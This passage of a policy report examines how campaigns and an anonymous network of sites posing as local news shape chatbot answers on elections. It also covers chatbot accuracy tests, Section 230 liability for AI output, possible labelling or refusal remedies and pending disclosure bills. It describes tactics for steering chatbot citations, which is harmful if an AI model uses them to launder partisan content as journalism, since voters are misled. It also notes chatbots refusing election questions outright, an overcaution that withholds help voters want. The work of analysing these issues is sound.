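Campaigns have good reason to care what chatbots say. NOTUS reported on a study that estimated people ask chatbots 650,000 political questions a week. The AI-marketing company Evertune did the research for Orchestra, a Democratic-aligned public relations firm. Both firms stand to gain if campaigns think chatbots matter, but even a much smaller figure would be worth a campaign's attention.

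To influence chatbots' answers, a campaign usually writes plain pages about each issue, puts voters' likely questions in the headings, and publishes the same position in several places. It then checks the results, which Democrats can do with Caucus AI, a tool built by Harris's former analytics chiefs. Evertune found that chatbots repeatedly used the issue pages of Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, because the pages were "detailed" and "clearly labeled". Republicans had the advantage on the economy because their argument for producing more energy and cutting the cost of government was consistent across sources, so chatbots reproduced it more coherently.

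AI search may not cite a candidate's website even if the site is well suited to it. In Campaigns & Elections, the Democratic researcher Mike Gehrke scored two candidates' sites from the 2025 race for governor of New Jersey on how well they suited AI search. He gave Republican Jack Ciattarelli's site 74 points and Democrat Mikie Sherrill's 66. But when Gehrke's team asked Google's AI what Ciattarelli would do on healthcare, it cited none of Ciattarelli's pages. Its sources included a union federation and Planned Parenthood, both of which had endorsed Sherrill.

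Gehrke blamed the lack of question-and-answer formatting and of code describing each page's contents. Sherrill benefited from an official congressional website and YouTube clips, and controlled about half the citations in Google's AI answers about her. The site with the higher score did worse, so the scores look like a poor guide to who gets cited, though this was only one race.

American Bridge 21st Century, one of the super PACs that didn't reply to NPR, began a serious push in 2025 to publish its research on Republican candidates in a form that chatbots can easily search, its vice president Kelsie Taggart told NOTUS. This shows an interest in reaching chatbots, but the group publishes that research openly under its own name, which is quite different from inventing newspapers.

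None of these methods is illegal in itself. A campaign's website needs the usual disclaimer, but federal election law doesn't restrict how the campaign words its headings.

### Where DiResta draws the line

Renée DiResta accepts that campaigns will tune their messages for chatbots, but considers it deception to pretend to be a news outlet. Ossoff's issue pages use some of the same techniques as the Beacon, but they clearly don't pose as news. A voter who sees the campaign's name beside a claim knows who is making it.

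An unlabelled issue page is harder to judge. Suppose a nonprofit backing McCann published a comparison of Michigan candidates on a site named Michigan Price Facts, without naming itself. Unlike the Beacon, the site wouldn't pose as a newspaper, so DiResta's objection to fake news outlets wouldn't apply. But neither site would disclose its funding, and DiResta also told NPR that doing so would be the ethical thing to do.

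The Beacon and Michigan Price Facts differ less in a chatbot's answer, because the voter sees little more than the site's name. A better test for chatbots may be whether the name in the citation gives a fair idea of who is behind the site. Both would fail, but the Beacon's name is worse because it suggests that independent journalists checked the claims. American Bridge is a borderline case because it uses its real name, but many voters wouldn't recognise it as a Democratic group.

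### What recent tests measured

Two tests run before the autumn campaign seem to give opposite impressions of chatbots. In one, Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions on politics, healthcare, foreign affairs and other news topics to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported in May that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained at least one factual error.

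An answer counted toward the 90% figure if it failed on any one of the three grounds. If an accuracy failure meant a factual error, at least 54% of the election answers failed only on bias or sourcing. Bias and sourcing are harder to score than facts, so the result depends heavily on what Forum AI considered a fair answer or a good source.

A test by NPR and NewsGuard in August had more encouraging results. They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots, while NPR collected results from four search engines. On average the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the story at the start,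 analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion.

NPR also found that chatbots left false stories entirely unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries above search results did so more often. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many supposed failures included useful context.

That success doesn't apply to the Beacon. A chatbot can reject a false story about a bombed monastery because fact-checkers and reporters have written about it. Nobody had debunked the Beacon's articles, which may not have contained anything false. A chatbot could score perfectly on the August test and still present a campaign's talking points as local reporting.

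A working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, whom NPR interviewed, found that AI tools make more mistakes when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. NPR also cited a study from Washington University in St. Louis, which found that the linked sources didn't support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews. Checking who owns a source wouldn't fix that problem, because a chatbot may misreport even a respectable newspaper.

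The companies responded to the August test much as OpenAI has promised to respond to complaints. Microsoft's search engine stopped producing AI summaries for the failed questions NPR had shared, and Google said it had updated some answers. Such fixes help people who later ask the same questions, but in a House race a reporter may not find the problem until most people have voted.

### Does Section 230 protect ChatGPT's summary?

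Section 230 is a 1996 law that shields online services from many lawsuits over what other people publish on them. It doesn't require OpenAI to disclose anything. It matters because a company has a stronger reason to check its chatbot's sources if it might have to pay damages for the chatbot's answers.

Under the law, a service isn't the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider" (quoted by Reason). If somebody libels a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the author but not Meta. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), it is unsettled whether an AI model's output counts as somebody else's information or the company's own speech.

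A link to the Beacon, or a passage quoted from it, is fairly clearly the Beacon's information. It is much more doubtful whether a sentence that ChatGPT composed counts as the Beacon's information. Chris Cox, the former Republican congressman who co-wrote Section 230, thinks the law doesn't protect such output. According to the description of the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, the law offers no protection for AI-generated content.

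AI companies could argue in their defence that a chatbot only recombines what other people wrote. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that this defence should fail when the false claim didn't exist before the chatbot made it. By the same reasoning, the defence would be strongest when ChatGPT accurately paraphrased a false claim from a website, and weaker when it produced a ranking of candidates that no source contained.

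Rulings on whether Section 230 protects companies that use AI are mixed so far. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* describes *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which a federal court in California held that a site kept its protection when it used AI to moderate posts. In two cases against Meta, the same court found that using AI to enhance or revise content, particularly advertisements, might not be protected. Summarising a web page seems closer to revising than to moderating. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) says that courts are becoming more reluctant to apply Section 230 to AI, at least when a company asks for an early dismissal.

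The best-known libel cases haven't answered the question. In July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed the conservative activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google to proceed. Starbuck alleges that Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, falsely accused him of sexual assault. The judge said that ordinary defamation precedents governed this early stage and left the novel issues for later, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

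In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT had falsely linked a radio host to embezzlement. According to Quinn Emanuel, the court relied partly on ChatGPT's warnings to users and OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* notes that OpenAI could have invoked Section 230 but didn't. According to the paper, the company had little reason to risk a bad precedent when it could win on other grounds.

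Whether Section 230 protects OpenAI makes little practical difference for the 2026 network. Bill Huizenga would have a weak libel case either way, because praising an opponent's plan as the most detailed isn't a false and damaging statement about him. Section 230 would matter more if a similar site falsely accused a candidate of a crime and ChatGPT repeated it.

### What could OpenAI do instead?

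The mildest remedy is to label sources. ChatGPT can already comment on them, as it did in the August test when it noted that figures for a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media. But chatbots don't do this reliably, and in NewsGuard's September audit they almost never identified partisan sites posing as local news as partisan.

Political labels such as "left-leaning" would start arguments about bias, and a mistaken one could drive readers away from a small newspaper. A factual label such as "created September 2026, owner not stated" would avoid most of these problems. It might make a genuine new outlet look suspicious, but the outlet could get "owner not stated" removed by naming its owner. Voters would have one more line to read, and some would ignore it.

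Ownership checks would go further by letting ChatGPT cite a site on election questions only if the site identified its publisher. Google's experience with news sites suggests how to limit the harm to small sites and to journalists at risk. Search Engine Land's *Google publishes Google News transparency policy for publishers* reports that Google tries to treat small sites that give this information in simple text the same as technically sophisticated ones, and that it makes allowances for places where naming journalists could endanger them.

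Even so, a volunteer who runs a neighbourhood newsletter might not want their name on it, and voters would lose accurate reporting from anonymous local writers. The check is also easy to evade. The operator of the 2026 network could have formed a company with a bland name, as the people behind Local Report did in 2021. Voters would then have seen the publisher's name without learning who was paying.

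A 90-day minimum age for cited sites would have excluded this entire network, because its sites were just over five weeks old when NPR tested ChatGPT. But the next operator could register the addresses in July or buy old ones, and One Nation's Alaska Navigator, registered in March, would have passed. The rule would also keep ChatGPT from citing a real newsroom founded in September to cover a neglected district until after the election, and readers would lose what might be the only independent reporting on the race. An exception for sites with a verifiable owner would reduce that harm.

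The bluntest option is to refuse to answer election questions. Google restricted election answers in Gemini ahead of the 2024 election, and Gemini still declined some of NPR's questions in October. Refusal prevents bad citations along with good ones, so small outlets lose readers who would have followed a link.

A complete refusal to answer would deprive voters of help that some of them want. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal voter who asked Claude how to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the top two in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Claude linked to voter guides, described the races and advised a vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass. It's reasonable to be uneasy about a chatbot recommending a candidate, but a complete refusal would also have withheld the guides. The voter might then have turned to a search engine, which in the August test was more likely than a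 chatbot to leave a false story unchallenged.

A narrower refusal would have fewer drawbacks. ChatGPT could decline to rank the candidates when the ranking depends on a site with no known owner, explain why, and link to each candidate's own website. The candidates' sites are just as partisan as the Beacon, but a voter in Kalamazoo would know whose they were.

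## Would proposed disclosure rules cover the network, and would courts allow them?

Most disclosure proposals pending in late 2026 would not cover the network, largely for the same reason that the current rules don't. They apply when somebody pays a platform, hires an influencer or makes a deepfake, and there is no sign that the network's operator did any of these. The main exception is the DISCLOSE Act, which would require a nonprofit to report what it paid a consultant to build the sites.

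None of the bills looks close to becoming law, and any that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse. No bill or petition appears to specifically cover political sites posing as local news, or links that a chatbot provides without being paid to.

### The Honest Ads Act

The Honest Ads Act is probably the best-known attempt to apply television's political advertising rules to online ads. The version introduced in Congress in 2023 died on 3 January 2025, according to BillTrack50's *Honest Ads Act*, and nobody seems to have reintroduced it as a separate bill.

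It would have extended the rule for late broadcast advertisements to messages "placed or promoted for a fee" on an online platform. The extended rule would not have covered the Kalamazoo Beacon's articles, because nobody is known to have paid OpenAI or any other platform to carry them. Platforms would also have had to keep a public record of political advertisements from anyone who bought more than $500 worth in a year. OpenAI bans political advertising, so it should have had no advertisements to record.

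A less prominent clause in the bill might have covered the opinion sites. It added any "paid internet, or paid digital communication" to the definition of a public communication and left the FEC to define the phrase, but the FEC could not include a message whose only cost was "internal resources, such as employee compensation". That exclusion would have little purpose if only payments for placement counted, so an outside consultant's fee arguably could have counted too. Under that reading, a nonprofit that paid a consultant $30,000 for the network might have needed disclaimers on the ten opinion sites, but not if its own staff had done the work.

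### The DISCLOSE Act

The DISCLOSE Act of 2026, which Sheldon Whitehouse introduced in the Senate on 4 March (U.S. Senate, 2026), goes further. All 47 senators who caucus with the Democrats and 139 House Democrats sponsor it, according to the Office of Senator Whitehouse (2026), but no Republican senator does. The bill was still in committee in August, when PolicySoup's *DISCLOSE Act of 2026* (2026) last recorded its status.

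An organisation would have to file a report within 24 hours of passing $10,000 in campaign-related spending in a two-year election cycle. The total would include the cost of any communication "produced for a fee" that names a federal candidate and supports or attacks one, even if it contains no appeal for votes. So both the Beacon's "news" articles and its opinion articles would count.

This affects whether the nonprofit with the $30,000 contract would have to report. If the money was split evenly, the 20 sites about House candidates cost about $16,200, which is over the threshold. The ten opinion sites alone cost about $8,100, which is under it. The report would name the consultant, the candidates and anyone who had given the nonprofit $10,000 or more, except donors who had forbidden it in writing to spend their money this way. If the bill had been law in September, NPR might have found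 most of its answer in a public filing.

But the duty applies only to organisations, so neither a wealthy person who hired the same consultant directly nor a volunteer would have to file. A nonprofit could also stay under the threshold by spending less. An operator who hired no one would pay about $940 for the whole network, including around $508 for the 20 House sites.

The operator could also claim to be a publisher, because the bill exempts stories and editorials in any "print, online, or digital newspaper, magazine, publication, or periodical" that no party, political committee or candidate owns or controls. The Honest Ads Act had a wider exemption that included any "blog, or platform". Such wording protects real online newsrooms, but it also adds to the incentive to imitate them that worries Napoli.

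The DISCLOSE Act might not change what visitors to the Beacon see. Section 404 rules out new internet disclaimers for anyone who doesn't already need one, so the nonprofit would have to tell the FEC about the sites but could leave its name off them. The Committee on House Administration Democrats (2026) say the bill would make groups disclose payments to influencers and put disclaimers on the resulting posts, which is hard to reconcile with Section 404.

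The bill's ban on foreign money would apply much more broadly. It would bar foreign governments and their agents from paying anyone for "internet activity" that supports or attacks a candidate for federal, state or local office. The ban would apply even without a placement fee, so it would cover the 37 sites if a foreign government had paid for them. Congress could use similar words in a disclosure rule for Americans, although the First Amendment gives Americans much stronger protection.

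### Bills on AI, influencers and sponsored answers

Several AI bills would not cover the network because it apparently consists of text. The *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026* (2026), which House members introduced in July, would require a notice on political advertisements with AI-generated images, audio or video. The *Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act* (2026), another House bill, covers audio and visual content more generally. Neither seems to apply to a written article about McCann's affordability plan, even if VisionHeight is right that AI wrote it.

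The AI Ads Act, introduced in the U.S. Senate and House in late July, would confirm that the ban on falsely claiming to speak for a campaign applies to AI-generated content. That ban doesn't seem to cover the Beacon. The FEC already applies it to AI-generated material, which is why, in *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), the agency turned down a request to write a new rule.

A bill on influencers would require disclaimers on internet content that a political committee pays for, according to Bill Sponsor's *Promoting Authenticity with Influencer Disclaimers Act* (2026). It exempts the committee's own website, which already needs a disclaimer under existing rules. If a super PAC had a consultant register the 37 sites, it could no longer avoid a disclaimer by arguing that the sites weren't its own. The bill would not affect a nonprofit or a volunteer. *Senate Democrat’s new bills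 would restrict AI-powered ads and paid influencers* (Tani, 2026) reported that Senator Adam Schiff was about to introduce a Senate version.

Campaign Legal Center's *Petition for Rulemaking to Require Disclaimers on Paid Political Communications* (2025) asks the FEC to require disclaimers when influencers create or promote political content for a fee. It defines influencers as individuals with a significant number of followers, a definition that does not fit a new, anonymous website well. The FEC also needs four commissioners to act on the petition.

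Still, the petition's argument against relying on spending reports alone is a good one. The Biden–Harris campaign reported paying nearly $4 million for "digital consulting" to an agency that works with influencers. The agency doesn't appear to list which influencers it uses, so voters can't connect the payment to a particular post. A report naming only the 2026 network's consultant could be just as unhelpful.

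The *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026), by Representative Seth Magaziner, comes closest to regulating what ChatGPT did. It would require operators of chatbots with more than 50,000 monthly users to disclose when a "commercial arrangement" influences an answer. Users could also ask whether any answer they received was subject to such an arrangement, and could sue for up to $1,000 per violation. Magaziner introduced the bill on 24 August, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026).

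The bill defines a commercial arrangement as an exchange of "money, data, preferential access, or other consideration". Letting OpenAI's crawlers in probably wouldn't count, because the network's operator got no promise in return. An answer based on a real newspaper's articles would apparently need a notice if OpenAI had paid for them, but an answer based on the Beacon would not. A suspicious voter who asked whether anyone had paid for the Beacon to appear in the answer would truthfully be told no, and might then trust the site more.

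### Rules that would reach an unpaid site

Congress could require disclosure based on spending to make a website rather than to place it. For example, it could require anyone who spends more than $5,000 in an election year on websites promoting or attacking federal candidates to name the funder on each site and in a report to the FEC. The DISCLOSE Act's phrase "produced for a fee" and Washington State's broad definition of political advertising are similar to this rule but not the same.

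This rule would cover the nonprofit and the wealthy donor, but not a volunteer who spent $940. Congress could avoid the problem with the "digital consulting" payments by also requiring the report to list the sites' addresses.

To cover the volunteer, a disclosure rule would have to depend on something other than money. It could apply to anyone who ran ten or more election sites under different names, and require each site to list the others. Renée DiResta made a similar point to NPR, but about ethics rather than law. The volunteer could remain anonymous, but readers of the Beacon would learn that the same person ran 36 other sites. An operator could avoid the rule by running fewer than ten sites.

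Congress could also require chatbot companies to show an "owner not stated" label when they cite a site that doesn't name its owner for information about a candidate. This is also a hypothetical example, and no pending bill seems to propose it. A major advantage is that voters who never leave ChatGPT would see the label, regardless of who built the site or how little it cost.

### Disclosure and the anonymous leaflet

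The Supreme Court has generally accepted disclosure requirements in elections. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), it upheld reporting requirements because they help voters evaluate candidates, deter corruption and make other campaign finance rules enforceable. The requirements also applied to individuals who independently spent more than $100, but the Court limited this rule to express advocacy. It also said groups could be exempted if disclosure would probably expose their supporters to threats or reprisals.

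In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Court let corporations spend unlimited sums on independent political speech, but eight of the nine justices upheld the disclaimer and reporting rules. Citizens United, which had made a film critical of Hillary Clinton and television advertisements for it, argued that disclosure should apply only to express advocacy or its equivalent. The Court disagreed and called disclosure "a less restrictive alternative to more comprehensive regulations of speech". The findings in the U.S. Senate's DISCLOSE Act quote that phrase.

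That ruling gives Congress a decent basis for covering the Beacon's "news" articles as well as its opinion articles. It is less certain how far the ruling's reasoning extends beyond broadcast advertisements shortly before an election. A court might treat websites differently because readers choose to visit them, as the FEC did in 2006, although that argument is weaker when a chatbot cites the site.

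The operator's best precedent is *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a proposed school tax. Some carried her name, and others were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 under a law against anonymous campaign literature. The Supreme Court ruled for her. It reasoned that the freedom to decide what to publish includes the choice to stay anonymous, and that people with unpopular views may need anonymity to avoid retaliation. It held that Ohio's interest in preventing fraud didn't justify a law that also covered truthful leaflets.

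The Court distinguished *Buckley* partly because a report of money spent reveals less than a name printed on the message. It also saw less risk of corruption because McIntyre had written about a local tax rather than a candidate.

A volunteer who built the 37 sites would, like McIntyre, have acted alone and spent little, and nobody has reported a false statement on the sites. The signature on some of McIntyre's leaflets even suggested a group, although she worked largely on her own. But an invented newspaper with a "local news" format misleads readers more than a vague signature does, and 37 sites can reach many more people than one person handing out leaflets. A court might therefore accept a narrower rule for networks, particularly one that required a list of connected sites rather than a name.

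*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) would make any of these rules harder to defend if Congress drafted it loosely. California had required charities to give the state the names of their major donors, which it said would help it investigate fraud. The Supreme Court struck the requirement down because the state collected the names from tens of thousands of charities but rarely used them to start an investigation. The Court held that a disclosure rule must be narrowly tailored to its purpose, though it need not be the least restrictive option.

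The DISCLOSE Act's sponsors point out in its findings that the case "did not involve campaign finance disclosure", but the Court applied the same general test as in *Buckley*, so a judge could carry the requirement over. A federal appeals court did so later in 2021, in *Gaspee Project v. Mederos*, and still upheld Rhode Island's campaign disclosure law. That law had a spending threshold and let donors avoid being named if they barred the use of their money for election spending. The DISCLOSE Act has both features and also exempts people who can show a serious risk of harassment.

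### Duties on publishers and chatbot companies

Courts have been more sceptical when a state puts the duty on whoever carries a political message. A Maryland law required online platforms, including newspapers' websites, to publish information about buyers of political advertisements and keep records for the state to inspect. The Washington Post and several Maryland newspapers sued, and a federal appeals court ruled for them in *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019).

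The court objected that Maryland was burdening neutral publishers instead of the people who wanted to influence voters. Publishers earn little from political advertisements, so they might stop accepting them, as Google had already done in Maryland. The law also fitted its purpose poorly. Maryland had passed it in response to Russian interference in 2016, but the Russian operatives had relied heavily on unpaid posts, which the law didn't cover. One reply, from the Honest Ads Act's findings, is that foreign operatives use paid advertisements to test messages and recruit an audience for later unpaid posts.

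The ruling covered only the publishers that had sued, and left open how such a law would apply to large social media companies. OpenAI is not a newspaper, and ChatGPT writes its own answers, so the government could argue that OpenAI isn't a neutral carrier. The government could also rely on cases that allow mandatory factual notices about commercial products. "Owner not stated" is factual, but it would describe somebody else's website, and the Supreme Court developed that rule for notices about a company's own services.

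The court's worry about incentives applies directly to chatbots. If any mistaken label could lead to a fine, OpenAI might stop ChatGPT from discussing House candidates or let it cite only large, familiar publishers, which would hurt voters and small newsrooms. A rule could reduce this risk by requiring only a reasonable effort and allowing time to correct mistakes.

*Kohls v. Bonta* shows what can happen to broader rules on AI and elections. Christopher Kohls made an AI-generated parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement. A federal district judge in California struck down a state law against deceptive AI election content. The judge found that the law covered far more speech than necessary and that the state could have relied more on people answering false claims. The law allowed labelled parody, but the required label would have filled the screen of Kohls' video. The judge also blocked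 a separate law that required large platforms to remove or label such content, because it conflicted with Section 230.

The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and both laws dealt with fabricated content, which nobody has reported finding on the 37 sites. The ruling does suggest that a short notice about ownership would fare better in court than a rule requiring officials to decide what is deceptive. The conflict with Section 230 would be a bigger problem for a state than for Congress, which can write an exception to its own law.

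EFF (2026), a digital rights group, made a related objection to a policy on AI accuracy that the FTC proposed in July. It argued that the FTC would become "an arbiter of which AI outputs are sufficiently accurate", and that the proposed disclaimers would make the First Amendment problem worse. A rule about ownership would avoid most of the first objection, because an official can check whether a site names its publisher without judging the article. But the rule would still force a company to add the government's chosen words to its answers.

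### The rule with the best chance

Courts would probably be most likely to uphold a rule requiring organisations to report substantial spending, close to an election, on websites about named candidates. Such a rule serves the interest in informed voting that *Buckley* and *Citizens United* recognised, and it applies to the speaker, which avoids the main problem in *McManus*. Filing a report with the FEC is also less intrusive than putting a name on the page, and a spending threshold would exempt people like McIntyre. Requiring the organisation's name on the website as well would be somewhat riskier, but still fairly easy to defend, since *Citizens United* upheld disclaimers on a nonprofit's advertisements.

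A list of connected sites would be more experimental, because it could apply to individuals who spend almost nothing. The chatbot label looks the most vulnerable to a legal challenge, although it would most help people who read only ChatGPT's answer.

The spending threshold is hard to set because AI has made websites so cheap. With a $10,000 threshold, the safest rule would miss a network built by one volunteer, even though the volunteer's articles could be as persuasive as a consultant's. With a $500 threshold, it would cover that volunteer, but also a retired teacher who paid a local designer $600 for a site criticising their member of Congress and who might have good reasons to stay anonymous.
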